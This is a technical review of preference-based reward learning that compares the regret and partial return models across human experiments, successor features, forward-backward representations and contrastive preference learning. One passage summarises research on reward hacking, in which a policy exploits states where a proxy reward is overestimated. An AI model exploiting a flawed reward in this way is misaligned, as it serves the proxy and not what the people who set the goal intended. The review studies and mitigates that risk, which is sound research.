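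In the first experiment, some participants saw each segment's regret or partial return next to the clip but were not told to use it. Over two rounds of data collection, 65 people saw regret, 64 saw partial return, and 50, the control group, saw neither. Showing these values required knowing the true reward, so the experiment tested whether people's preferences can be influenced at all. The control group's 1,793 preferences closely resemble Knox and colleagues' dataset in size and design. The paper doesn't state whether the two datasets overlap, so it isn't safe to count them as separate confirmations.

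The second experiment trained people, with 10 in each group. The regret group learned to work out the highest final score still possible after each segment, practised on 12 pairs of segments with feedback, and then judged 50 pairs without any numbers on the screen. A follow-up with new groups of 10 gave the same training but then switched to a different game, with a spaceship, asteroid fields and different reward values. The third experiment, with 9 people in each group, changed only the question people were asked. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to get them to judge by regret, and "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" by partial return.

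The table shows the percentage of choices that agreed with the target model.

| Method | Regret: control group | Regret: influenced group | Partial return: control group | Partial return: influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | 55.9 | 75.8 | 48.6 | 75.3 |
| Training | 68.8 | 75.4 | 53.7 | 75.5 |
| Training, then a new game | 72.9 | 72.6 | 60.0 | 86.3 |
| Different question | 69.9 | 68.7 | 54.8 | 65.2 |

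In the delivery game, showing people the numbers and training them both worked. Even when regret was shown on the screen, about a quarter of choices went against it. The regret question had no significant effect, while the partial return question had a modest one.

Regret training did not carry over to the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since people had to learn two games and a fairly difficult calculation. On seven-point scales, the regret group found it harder to stay focused than the partial return group (2.4 against 1.2) and rated its own ability to do the calculation lower (4.6 against 6.0). But 2.4 is near the easy end of the scale. The researchers also mention another possible explanation, that there was little room for improvement. The control group already agreed with regret 73% of the time, and no group in any of the experiments got above 76%.

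People also seemed to find regret a more sensible rule than partial return. After training in the delivery game, those who had learned regret rated their agreement with it at 6.3 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.2 for those who had learned partial return. This is some evidence that regret describes what people value, even if they can't always calculate it.

The effect on learned rewards was less consistent. In all four rows of the table, rewards learned from the regret groups led to near-optimal driving more often than those from the control groups. This was true even in the new game, where training hadn't changed how well regret predicted the choices, so closer agreement with the model can't explain the improvement there. It may be due to chance, since the paper compares curves without using a statistical test. Training people to use partial return made the learned reward worse in the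 delivery game, probably because of the constant shift again, although the paper concludes that all the training helped. Adding 50 computer-labelled pairs, in which one segment reached the destination early, improved the results considerably.

The groups were small, and the significance tests treat every preference as a separate observation, although each person supplied about 50. This probably makes the effects look more certain than they are.

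The last experiment, with 10 people per group, added tunnels to the map that sent the van to another tunnel at random. A good decision could then turn out badly, so regret and the deterministic formula, which is based on what actually happened, give different answers. Without any attempt to influence them, people's choices agreed with regret 66% of the time and with the deterministic formula 68% of the time, too close to tell which one they follow. Asking about "better decision-making" lowered the agreement with regret to 61%, though not significantly. A question meant to draw attention to outcomes, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", made the choices significantly more probable under the regret model. This effect was unintended and suggests that researchers can't yet predict how wording affects this kind of judgement.

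### Missing comparisons

Neither Knox and colleagues nor Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report a comparison of estimated regret with exact regret. On grids this small, a program could learn from the same preferences using exact values, or record how far the estimated values fall below V* as the weights change. Either test would show how much accuracy the approximation loses.

With 300 or more preferences, the regret learner still failed on 3 to 5 of the 100 random grids, and going from 300 to 3,000 didn't help. The identifiability proof guarantees success given unlimited data and exact regret. The remaining failures could come from policies missing from the set, unstable training or too little data, and the published results don't show which. The papers also don't vary the number of stored policies or compare ways of choosing them.

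All of these experiments used small grids and a handful of reward features. The papers report no tests with robots, continuous states or rewards represented by a neural network. In the delivery task, the true reward was designed as a weighted sum of six features, and the program received exactly those six. The participants had also learned that reward before they made any choices.

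## What does the linearity assumption rule out, and what can replace it?

Unlike the delivery task, most tasks don't come with a list of the features that determine the reward. Using the reward itself as a feature would satisfy the linearity assumption, but the reward is unknown in preference learning.

Barreto and colleagues suggest using supervised learning to fit both the features and the weights to observed rewards. But a preference dataset contains only choices between segments, not rewards. Each change to the features φ also makes all the stored successor features ψ out of date. The features therefore have to be chosen first, and linearity then restricts the reward to weighted sums of those features.

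One-hot features avoid the restriction, but a grid of 100 cells and four actions then needs 40,000 weights, one for every combination of state, action and next state. The learned reward also doesn't carry over to other tasks, as Knox and colleagues note. Unlike a weight on coins, a weight on moving east from cell 37 is useless in a town with a different layout.

### Where a weighted sum goes wrong

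Suppose a person assigns a reward of 2 to each coin and −3 to each time the van drives down a street with a school. The program has features for fuel and coins but none for the school. If the only coin in the training segments lies in the school street, a coin weight of −1 explains the person's choices perfectly. More preferences from the same map won't reveal the mistake, but in a new town the van will avoid coins.

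In deterministic tasks without discounting, comparing two segments with the same start state, end state and feature totals directly tests for a missing feature. Their regrets are equal under any weights, so the model predicts a preference probability of 0.5. If people reliably prefer one of the two, they care about something that the features leave out.

Interactions between features can make a linear reward inaccurate even when it includes every relevant feature. Suppose a customer wants one cake, from either of two bakeries. One cake earns 1, no cake earns 0, and two cakes also earn 0 because the second goes to waste. Let x₁ be 1 if the van brings a cake from the first bakery and 0 otherwise, and define x₂ the same way for the second bakery. The table shows the least-squares fits when all four cases are equally common.

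| x₁ | x₂ | True reward | Linear fit with a constant | Linear fit without a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

The average reward is 0.5 whether or not the van stops at the first bakery, so x₁ gets a weight of zero. x₂ also gets a weight of zero, which leaves only the constant. Without a constant, the fit is arguably worse, because it ranks two cakes highest.

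Learning from choices doesn't help. Suppose the van picks one of the four options, and the person always prefers one cake to none or two. These four comparisons have feature differences of (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (−1, 0), which add up to zero. At w = (0, 0), every prediction is 0.5 and the gradient is proportional to that sum, so the weights don't move. With only one decision to make, the loss is convex, so the best possible fit is still to predict 0.5 for every comparison, even though the person is perfectly consistent.

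Adding the product x₁x₂ as a third feature solves the problem, since the reward is exactly x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. A linear reward can use non-linear features, but it is hard to know which ones to add. Six on/off features have 15 pairwise products and 64 possible combinations, and every extra feature makes it harder to build a good policy set.

Thresholds cause a similar problem. Suppose the van can drive at up to 50 km/h without penalty but receives a penalty of 10 at 60 km/h. If speed is the feature, the best-fitting straight line through the rewards at 30, 40, 50 and 60 km/h predicts 2, −1, −4 and −7. This line penalises harmless increases in speed, and going from 50 to 60 lowers the predicted reward by only 3 instead of 10. *Successor Feature Representations* (Reinke and Alameda-Pineda, 2021) gives the related example of a reward that peaks at a preferred value. A single weight on the feature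 can't represent that peak because it can only favour higher values or lower ones.

*Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks* (Grimm, Higgins and colleagues, 2019) divides each feature's range into bins and uses one on/off feature per bin. The program can then learn a separate reward for each range of speeds, and it fits the speed limit exactly if a bin ends at 50. Four quantities with ten bins each give 40 features. But separate bins for each quantity can't represent interactions between quantities, and a feature for every combination of bins would require 10,000 features.

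Preferences can also depend on what happened earlier. Grimm and colleagues exclude tasks such as cooking a meal, where the order of the steps matters. No function of a single transition, linear or not, can reward the right order unless the state records the steps taken so far. Coins that disappear once collected raise the same issue, because the state then has to include which coins are left. Ten such coins multiply the number of states by 1,024. Coins in the delivery task stay where they are, which avoids the problem.

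### How reward errors become regret errors

*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests using the best linear approximation of the reward when the features fit it only roughly. We can calculate how this might affect regret.

Suppose the approximation gets the reward of every transition right to within ε. As with a change of weights, the return of any fixed policy is then off by at most ε/(1 − γ). Since V* is the highest of these returns, it is wrong by at most the same amount, and so is Q*. Regret is V* − Q*, and the two errors can have opposite signs, so for one step

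|estimated regret − true regret| ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

In the cake example, the fit with a constant underestimates V* by 0.5 and overestimates the value of bringing two cakes by 0.5, so a mistake with a regret of 1 appears to have no regret. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is absent only because the reward arrives once.

Small reward errors can distort the regret estimate more when they repeat. Suppose the van must choose between two endless roads with no way back. Both give a true reward of 0 on every step, but the approximation gives +0.1 on one road and −0.1 on the other. At γ = 0.9, the roads appear to be worth 1 and −1, so choosing the second has an estimated regret of 2, exactly the bound, when it should be 0. At γ = 0.999, the same reward errors produce an estimated regret of 200.

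For deterministic transitions, the bound doesn't grow with the length of the segment. The discounted regret of n steps is

regret(σ) = V*(start) − discounted partial return − γⁿV*(end)

These three terms are wrong by at most ε/(1 − γ), ε(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) and γⁿε/(1 − γ), which again add up to 2ε/(1 − γ). Comparing two segments can double the error, but if they start in the same state, the error in V*(start) cancels and the comparison is still wrong by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

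Even perfect planning can't remove the error caused by approximating a nonlinear reward with a linear one, because the plan optimizes the wrong reward. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda cite a transfer bound that adds separate terms for the distance from the true reward to the nearest linear one, the distance from that linear reward to the nearest task already solved, and the error in the learned values. Storing more policies reduces only the distance to a solved task.

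A good average fit may also come with a large ε. Least squares minimises the average squared error on recorded transitions, while V* depends on the best policy, which may visit states anywhere in the environment. If the approximation greatly overestimates the reward in some rarely visited states, planning will tend to favour policies that reach them.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, address this risk by training a policy for the worst case. They start with an imperfect reward that correlates with the true one on the states a reference policy visits, then optimise the policy for the least favourable reward that has the same correlation with the imperfect one. In one version, they also assume that the true reward is linear in known features, which narrows the set of possible rewards and shows which features would do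 the most harm. Both versions had better worst-case returns than an earlier method across five test environments. But if a feature is missing, the linear version's set of possible rewards may exclude the true one. The method also needs an initial reward, and they don't apply it to preferences or regret.

### Features with too little data

A feature can be included in the reward and still get an unreliable weight. For example, someone teaching a robot to carry a knife across a kitchen may carefully keep the knife away from the stove but pay less attention to its distance from people. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) calls such neglected features underspecified.

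The method first uses demonstrations to sort candidate features into well-taught, underspecified and irrelevant, with a language model judging relevance. It keeps what the demonstrations revealed about the well-taught weights, resets the underspecified weights to an uninformative prior, and holds the irrelevant weights near zero. The robot then asks the person for preferences between trajectories that differ in the underspecified features, and tells them to watch for those features. In simulations with a robot arm, the corrected prior beat the standard way of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the robot asked only a few questions. In a user study, both the corrected prior and telling people which features to watch for improved the learned reward.

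Merker and colleagues assume that people compare summed rewards, and nobody seems to have adapted the method to regret. A version for regret would probably need different questions, because two clips that differ only in the robot's distance from a person may end in states with very different futures, and regret includes those futures. The program would have to find pairs whose successor features differ in the right way. In any case, the method can't find a feature that nobody put on the candidate list.

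### Learning the features

A program can also learn features from raw observations. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) did this for five Atari games. They trained a neural network on four self-supervised tasks, whose answers come from the recorded gameplay: predicting the action taken between two game states, predicting the next state, estimating the time between two states, and reconstructing an image from a compressed version. A fifth task was predicting which of two demonstrations ranked higher. They then froze the network, used 64 of its internal activations as φ, and learned a weighted sum of these as the reward.

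The reward for each game was learned from 12 mediocre demonstrations, with every pair ranked by the true score. The table compares an agent trained on this reward with one trained on the reward from T-REX, an earlier method that fits a whole network to the rankings.

| Game | Best demonstration | Linear reward on learned features | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 221 |
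| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 1,033 |

A linear reward was therefore not a serious limitation once the features were good, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of linearity, because T-REX had no self-supervised tasks. Brown and colleagues warn that features trained only on rankings may overfit a small number of preferences. Combining all five tasks worked better than using either the ranking task or the self-supervised tasks alone.

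The learned reward still had serious faults. In Beam Rider, Brown and colleagues tested a policy that does nothing and so survives until the emulator stops after about 100,000 steps. It scores 0, but the learned reward gave it an average predicted return of 102.5, compared with 57.6 for a partly trained agent that scores 2,587. They suspected that the reward included a small bonus for every step. They had sampled many weight vectors that fitted the rankings, so they could see that the prediction was very uncertain. In Breakout, ranking two more examples, one of them the idle policy, corrected a similar mistake.

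Brown and colleagues assumed that people compare summed rewards, which requires no planning, instead of estimating regret. They had recognised that optimal values were the bottleneck in older methods and had considered approximating them quickly. Their assumption let them generate 100,000 weight vectors in about five minutes on a laptop, whereas the older approach would have taken more than ten hours of training to generate one.

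Knox and colleagues suggest using features like these in Algorithm 1, but report no experiments with them. The features would have to be meaningful in more states for regret than for partial return, which uses φ only on the segments that people compare. Regret also uses φ in the states that the stored policies visit afterwards. A network trained on a dozen demonstrations may produce meaningless features in states that none of the demonstrations reached, and ψ would add up those features over thousands of steps.

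Self-supervised features also have a mixed record with successor features. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, compared ten kinds of features on 13 simulated control tasks. Their agents learned from recorded behaviour without rewards, then had to act well as soon as they received a reward function, a setting called zero-shot reinforcement learning. Results were inconsistent for features from image compression, transition prediction and a method related to action prediction, which resemble three of Brown and colleagues' tasks. Laplacian eigenfunctions, which give similar values to states that are close together in time, did well. Brown and colleagues' features may have been useful because of their ranking task, the only one of the five that depends on what people want.

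Knox and colleagues also suggest training a neural network reward with the partial return model, removing its last layer and using the activations underneath as φ. The last layer is a weighted sum of those activations, so the regret learner could reproduce the old reward exactly and then improve the weights. Again, they offer this only as a promising idea.

Learning features with the partial return model could carry over that model's weaknesses. Because of the constant-shift problem, training may not push the network to learn a feature for the penalty on each step. Adding a feature that always equals 1 would fix that. A harder problem arises if people take the future into account. Marklund and colleagues showed that the partial return learner can then learn a state's value instead of its reward. Its features might measure progress towards the goal without distinguishing the goal from the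 steps that lead there, and no choice of weights could recover the difference.

### When learned features collapse

Learning φ and ψ at the same time can fail with the usual training loss for successor features, which is the square of the gap in their Bellman equation, φ + γψ(next) − ψ(now). *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (Chua, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network can make this loss zero without learning anything, by keeping φ and ψ constant with φ = (1 − γ)ψ. At γ = 0.9, for example, the network could output φ = 0.1 and ψ = 1 everywhere, because 0.1 + 0.9 − 1 = 0. In the paper's experiments, training with this loss pushed the representations of different states together.

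A complete collapse would give every action and every state the same successor features. The estimated regret, V̂ − Q̂, would then be zero on every step, and the model would predict 0.5 for every pair.

Chua and colleagues prevent the collapse by training ψ·w to predict returns and φ·w to predict the observed rewards, which constant features can't do if the rewards vary. Their method matched or outperformed existing ones in two- and three-dimensional mazes and simulated robot control. They also found that older safeguards, such as making the network reconstruct its input, can slow learning.

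Preference data contain no observed rewards, so this solution isn't directly available. Using the current estimate r̂ instead wouldn't stop φ from collapsing to a constant, because a constant φ also makes r̂ constant and the two would agree perfectly. The preferences might prevent the collapse, since constant features predict them badly, but Chua and colleagues don't test this. Freezing φ before learning ψ is safer, because the Bellman equation has only one solution when the features and policy are fixed and γ is below 1.

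### Counting combinations of features

Reinke and Alameda-Pineda keep the features but drop the weighted sum. They allow the reward to be any function R(φ), and replace ψ with a function ξ that gives the expected discounted number of times each feature vector will occur. For discrete features, a policy's value is then

Q^π(s, a) = Σ_φ R(φ) ξ^π(s, a, φ)

The van's third policy takes the detour, with φ = (1, 1), and then the scenic road, with φ = (4, 1), for a total of ψ = (5, 2). Suppose the penalty for fuel is the square of the amount burned on each step, perhaps because heavy use damages the engine. The penalty for this trip is 1 + 16 = 17. A trip that burns 2 units and then 3 has the same fuel total but a penalty of 4 + 9 = 13. The value therefore can't be computed from ψ, but it can be computed from ξ, which counts (1, 1) and (4, 1) separately.

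This method also handles thresholds and interactions. In the cake example, ξ has separate entries for neither, either one alone, and both, so R can give each its correct reward. Its transfer bound has terms for the distance to a task already solved and for errors in ξ, but none for the distance to the nearest linear reward. Since R depends only on φ, the method can't help with missing features or with history that the state leaves out.

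For discrete features, Reinke and Alameda-Pineda show that the problem is equivalent to a linear one, with a one-hot feature for each possible feature vector. Algorithm 1 would therefore work unchanged, with a table of rewards for combinations in place of w. Nobody appears to have tried this. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda either give the agent the reward function or let it learn one from observed rewards, never from preferences. The table has 64 entries for six on/off features, but a million for six features with ten levels each. Continuous features require an integral over all possible values, which the program has to approximate.

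### Forward-backward representations

Forward-backward representations avoid choosing features by hand and were the most successful method in Touati and colleagues' tests. For each policy in a large family, they approximate the expected discounted number of visits to every state s′ after action a in state s:

visits to s′ ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′)ρ(s′)

F and B are neural networks that output vectors of length d. The vector z identifies the policy, and ρ(s′) is how often s′ occurs in the training data. Multiplying the visits by the reward in each state and adding them up gives the policy's value:

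Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z)·Σ ρ(s′)B(s′)r(s′)

The sum on the right is a vector that describes the reward. Training makes policy z choose the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z, so if we set z to this vector, the policy is optimal for the reward and F(s, a, z)·z is Q*. The features can't collapse to zero because constant outputs of zero don't solve the training equation.

This method would work for any reward if the factorisation were exact, but in continuous spaces an exact factorisation requires infinitely long vectors. Touati and colleagues explain that with finite d, the policies are exactly optimal only for rewards that are weighted sums of the d outputs of B. The method therefore still assumes linearity, but it learns the features from how states follow one another. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) describes it as projecting the reward onto learned features, and *Maximum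 Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the task vector by linear regression.

*Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) justifies the projection when the possible rewards are random noise. Planning for the projected reward is then the best strategy on average, because the part of the reward outside the features is equally likely to help or hurt. This assumption is reasonable for an agent that knows nothing about its future tasks. But a person who cares about the school street cares about it every time, so the error doesn't average out.

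Forward-backward representations would suit regret estimation in some ways. They need no stored list of policies, and the regret of a step would be the highest F(s, b, z)·z over all actions b minus F(s, a, z)·z for the action a that was taken, which can't be negative. The program has no rewards from which to calculate z, but it could adjust z directly until the predicted preferences matched the data. None of the forward-backward work described here does this.

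The closest published work is probably *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* by Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), which finds z while the agent is acting. The agent keeps a range of plausible reward weights, follows the most promising policy, and narrows the range as rewards arrive. On standard benchmarks, it identified a new task within a handful of episodes. But someone has to supply a numerical reward for each step, and the "regret" in the paper's guarantee is the return the agent loses while learning, which is unrelated to how people judge segments.

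Forward-backward methods also assume that the objective is a sum of rewards over steps. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) extends them to other objectives, such as exploring widely. The regret model would need a new definition of regret to use these objectives, because V* and Q* are sums of rewards.

### Letting the reward be non-linear

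*Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) mentions two families of methods that don't depend on linear features. One learns a model of the environment and plans in it. This works with any reward function but requires planning again each time r̂ changes, which successor features were meant to avoid.

The other family trains a network on many randomly generated rewards to turn a description of a reward into a policy. In preference learning, the current r̂ could supply the description, since it can score any transition. The network might then estimate optimal values for a non-linear r̂ without planning again. How well this worked would depend on whether the random rewards resembled those that arise during learning, much as how well stored policies work depends on the weights used to generate them. There seem to be no published attempts to estimate regret from preferences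 this way.

A compromise would be to use a non-linear network for r̂ and project it onto fixed features only when estimating values. In a deterministic task, the program would calculate partial return exactly from r̂ and use the projection for V*(start) and V*(end). The policy could then train on the full non-linear reward. Projection error would still affect the two state values, and regrets could be negative because the partial return and the state values would come from slightly different rewards. This would be fairly easy to test on a grid, where exact regret is available for comparison.

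### Errors in the successor features

Rupf and colleagues' proof separately assumes a linear reward and perfect successor features, and either assumption can fail while the other holds. In the cake example, ψ can be exact while the reward is badly wrong. With one-hot features on a city map, the reward is linear by construction, but learning ψ accurately may be infeasible. The table shows which remedies apply to each problem.

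| Problem | Would better features help? | Would more accurate ψ help? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing feature, interaction or threshold | Yes | No |
| Reward depends on unrecorded history | Only if the state also records it | No |
| Network errors in ψ | Not necessarily; more features mean more to learn | Yes |
| Too few stored policies | No | No; the set needs more policies |

If even exact regret, computed on a small grid, predicts held-out preferences badly, either the features are wrong or people aren't judging by regret.

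Large environments make ψ harder to learn for reasons unrelated to linearity. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) handles changes in how the environment responds to actions, such as different wind conditions for a drone. It represents transition probabilities, like rewards, as weighted sums, so that one learned representation can adapt to new rewards and new dynamics. On a grid benchmark with unseen combinations of both, its agent's policy accuracy was 93.6%, compared with 86.7% for a standard successor-feature method. This could avoid relearning ψ when roads change, but the method still assumes linear rewards and doesn't use preferences.

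Good scores in such tests don't guarantee good regret estimates. Touati and colleagues' forward-backward agents reached 85% of the performance of agents trained with the reward on the same data, but acting well only requires ranking the actions correctly. If a network halves every value, the agent behaves the same way, but a regret difference of 4 shrinks to 2 and the predicted preference falls from 0.98 to 0.88.

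Some training methods make this worse. Touati and colleagues found that their successor-feature agents performed better when the network learned only each policy's value for its own reward, instead of the full vector ψ. That value is enough for an agent that always uses the policy matched to its task. But Algorithm 1 evaluates every stored policy under weights it wasn't trained for, and a network trained this way may get those values wrong.

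## Can regret be used without estimating optimal values at all?

A program can use regret without computing V* or Q* if it does not learn the reward function. The regret preference model depends on the reward only through the optimal advantage A*, so the program can fit A* directly to people's choices, or fit a policy and derive A* from it.

### Fitting the optimal advantage

In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues write both preference models in the same form:

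P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = logistic(Σ g over σ₁ − Σ g over σ₂)

The function g scores a single step. It is the reward in the partial return model and A* in the regret model. To learn A*, the program represents g with a table or a neural network and minimises the usual cross-entropy loss. The agent then takes the action with the highest score in each state. This requires no planning, policy set or reward features.

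A program that assumes partial return fits the same g to the same data and treats the result as a reward. If people judge by regret, the result is an approximation of A* instead. In the grid example, where every step has a true reward of −1, the program would learn a score of 0 for steps towards the goal and −2 for steps away from it, up to an additive constant.

Using the exact A* as a reward does no harm, because its highest value in every state is 0. The best possible return is therefore also 0, and an agent earns it only by always taking optimal actions. The discount factor stops mattering because no future reward is worth waiting for. Learning also gets easier. For deterministic transitions, A* is r + γV*(next) − V*(now), so a bad decision lowers the reward immediately instead of many steps later. On 100 small grids, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from an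 advantage function fitted to 100,000 noiseless preferences than from the true reward.

Marklund and colleagues' stepping-stone trap doesn't arise here because, unlike bootstrapped return, regret subtracts the value of the starting state. Staying put on the stepping stone therefore counts as a mistake.

But a learned advantage function has errors, and the constant shift returns. This doesn't affect an agent that picks the highest-scoring action in each state, but it may affect one that treats the scores as rewards. If the scores around some loop add up to a positive number, that agent circles forever. If every loop has a negative total, it heads for a terminal state even when it should keep going. Knox and colleagues used this rule to predict which of the two agents would do better in 1,080 runs on small grids. The agents' performance differed in only 75 runs, and the prediction was right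 in 73 of them.

Padding segments that end early pushes the highest score in each state towards 0. This greatly improved the agent that used the scores as rewards and made no noticeable difference to the other agent. (The caption of the paper's plot swaps the two agents, apparently by mistake.) Knox and colleagues think these findings may explain why partial return works so well in practice. They still recommend acting on the advantage directly, because running reinforcement learning on it takes extra computation and can only recover a policy that can be read directly from the scores.

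### Replacing the advantage with a policy

A freely fitted g may not be the optimal advantage of any reward function. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, including Knox, 2023) avoids this by learning a policy instead of g.

Their method, CPL, relies on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which gives the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably. The agent maximises the expected discounted sum of r − α log π(a|s), where α sets the size of the bonus. The optimal state value then includes the bonus:

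V*(s) = Σₐ π*(a|s) [Q*(s, a) − α log π*(a|s)]

At the optimum, the agent can't gain by moving a little probability from one action to another, so the quantity in square brackets must be the same for every action. V*(s) is the average of that quantity, so the two are equal:

Q*(s, a) − α log π*(a|s) = V*(s)

Rearranging gives A*(s, a) = α log π*(a|s). We can put this into the regret preference model and replace π* with the policy π that the program is learning:

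P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = logistic(Σ γᵗα log π(aₜ|sₜ) over σ₁ − Σ γᵗα log π(aₜ|sₜ) over σ₂)

The formula contains no values, rewards, features or transition probabilities. Training is ordinary supervised learning, which makes the actions in preferred segments more likely relative to those in rejected segments.

The entropy bonus changes the meaning of regret slightly. The table shows the van with a coin price of 5 and α = 1.

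| Step | Probability under π* | Standard regret | Maximum-entropy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct at A | 0.002 | 6 | 6.13 |
| Detour at A | 0.998 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Finish at B | 0.12 | 2 | 2.13 |
| Scenic at B | 0.88 | 0 | 0.13 |

Even the best action at B has some regret, because the optimal policy doesn't always take it. As α shrinks, the last two columns converge. With continuous actions, such as a robot's motor commands, π is a probability density and can exceed 1, so this kind of regret can be negative.

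The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, which rules out the constant shift. It also means that any policy CPL learns is optimal for some reward function, such as α log π. Hejna and colleagues prove that, with unlimited regret-based preferences, CPL finds the optimal policy for the true reward.

With limited data, many policies fit the preferences equally well. Suppose a state has three actions, and people have compared only the first two, preferring each half the time. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give the same loss as 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, although the second set favours an action nobody has judged. Hejna and colleagues therefore give the rejected segment a smaller weight in the loss, which favours policies that make the recorded actions probable. They also usually start by training the policy to imitate the data.

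### How well CPL worked

The 2023 experiments used six simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, such as opening a drawer and pressing a button. The segments were 64 steps long and came from policies that succeeded about half the time. A fully trained agent supplied the labels by estimating regret. The main comparison method, P-IQL, fits a reward under the partial return model and then runs reinforcement learning on recorded data.

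CPL outperformed the earlier methods on five of the six tasks when given object positions as numbers. With camera images as input, it beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on one when the dataset compared every pair of segments, and the two performed about equally when comparisons were sparse. CPL had 2.1 million parameters and trained in 10.2 hours, while P-IQL had 9.6 million and took 16.5 hours. CPL also did well on three of four simulated walking and hopping datasets with 100 or 500 human preferences, but scored 48 on the fourth, where P-IQL scored 72.

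These tests showed that regret-based learning could work with images and neural networks, which nobody had demonstrated with successor features. The robot-arm labels came from estimated regret, so they aren't evidence that people judge by regret.

CPL's lead over P-IQL hasn't held up. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on six MetaWorld tasks with four kinds of dataset, and P-IQL did better in 23 of the 24 cases. Its labels may have been noisier than the original ones, but both methods used the same labels. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on ten MetaWorld tasks. With 500 preferences, average success was 68% for CPL and 71% for P-IQL. With 50 preferences, it was 43% for CPL, compared with 46% for imitating the data.

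Taranovic and colleagues return to fitting the advantage directly, but use its total over a segment instead of its value at each step. A preference between two segments constrains only the totals of their scores, so a network can rank segments well while crediting the wrong steps. Their method, PAWS, gives each whole segment a weight that grows exponentially with its total advantage, then trains a policy to imitate the weighted data. With 500 preferences, this raised average success to 78%, compared with 63% to 67% when the same kinds of network weighted individual steps. PAWS also had the highest success rates on two tasks labelled by ten people. Its data came from policies of clearly different skill, so good steps tended to occur together. Taranovic and colleagues expect it to do less well when a segment mixes good and bad actions.

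Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, extend CPL to tasks where some behaviour is unsafe. People compare segments for quality and mark each one safe or unsafe, and the method learns a policy from both kinds of feedback without modelling reward or cost. Here A* is α log(π*/π_ref), so an action has low regret if the optimal policy makes it more probable than a reference policy does. The method outperformed competitors that had access to the true rewards and costs. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) acknowledges that learning a reward under the partial return model would lead to an equivalent optimal policy, but uses CPL to avoid reinforcement learning.

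### Regret that depends on who was acting

Cho and colleagues object that A* assumes perfect behaviour after the step in question. They define the regret of a step as V*(s) − Q^π(s, a), where π is the behaviour policy, the one that produced the segment. In the maximum-entropy setting, they prove that

regret = −α log π*(a|s) + α × (expected future divergence of π from π*)

The divergence is the discounted sum, over the states π later visits, of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If π acts optimally from then on, this term is zero and CPL's formula remains.

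The two definitions can give different regrets for the same clip. Suppose the coin price is 5 and a van takes the detour because it is following policy 2, which will then finish. Ignoring the entropy bonus, the detour has a regret of 0 under the usual definition, but 5 − 3 = 2 under Cho and colleagues'. If the clip also shows the van finishing, their definition adds another 2 for that step. The total is then 4, although the trip earned only 2 less than the best one, because their definition counts the same mistake twice.

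It is unclear whether people judge this way, since someone who watches a short clip may not know what the van would have done next. Still, the method did better than CPL in 22 of the 24 cases and better than P-IQL in 14. It requires the behaviour policy's action probabilities. When these are missing, one can assume that the policy always takes the recorded action. This reduced performance only slightly when all the data came from similar policies, and considerably more when they came from policies of different skill.

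Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, drop the optimal policy because the person may not know it. They assume that people add up a segment's rewards and their estimate of what the policy they are watching would earn after it ends. This needs no optimal values, but it is a form of bootstrapped return and no longer compares behavior with the best possible decision.

### When a segment is a single response

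Preference data for chatbots usually consist of two responses to the same prompt. If we treat the prompt as the state s and each whole response as one action, the state value cancels out of the comparison:

[V*(s) − Q*(s, a₂)] − [V*(s) − Q*(s, a₁)] = Q*(s, a₁) − Q*(s, a₂)

If the conversation ends after the response, Q* is the reward for that response, so regret and partial return predict identical preferences. Hejna and colleagues show that direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular way to train language models on preferences without a reward model, is then a special case of CPL.

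In a longer conversation, Q* includes the effects of later turns, so the two models mean different things. But Knox and colleagues point out that a developer would run the same program under either model, fitting a score to pairs of responses and then training the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. If the score is a reward, the developer has to explain why training ignores the rewards of later turns, which amounts to setting γ to 0. If the score is A*, it already accounts for those rewards, so maximising it one turn at a time is correct.

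The choice matters again if people compare stretches of several turns. With γ = 0, the partial return model would ignore everything after the first response, as Knox and colleagues note in their slides, while the regret model would count every turn. It also matters if the developer wants a reward function for planning whole conversations.

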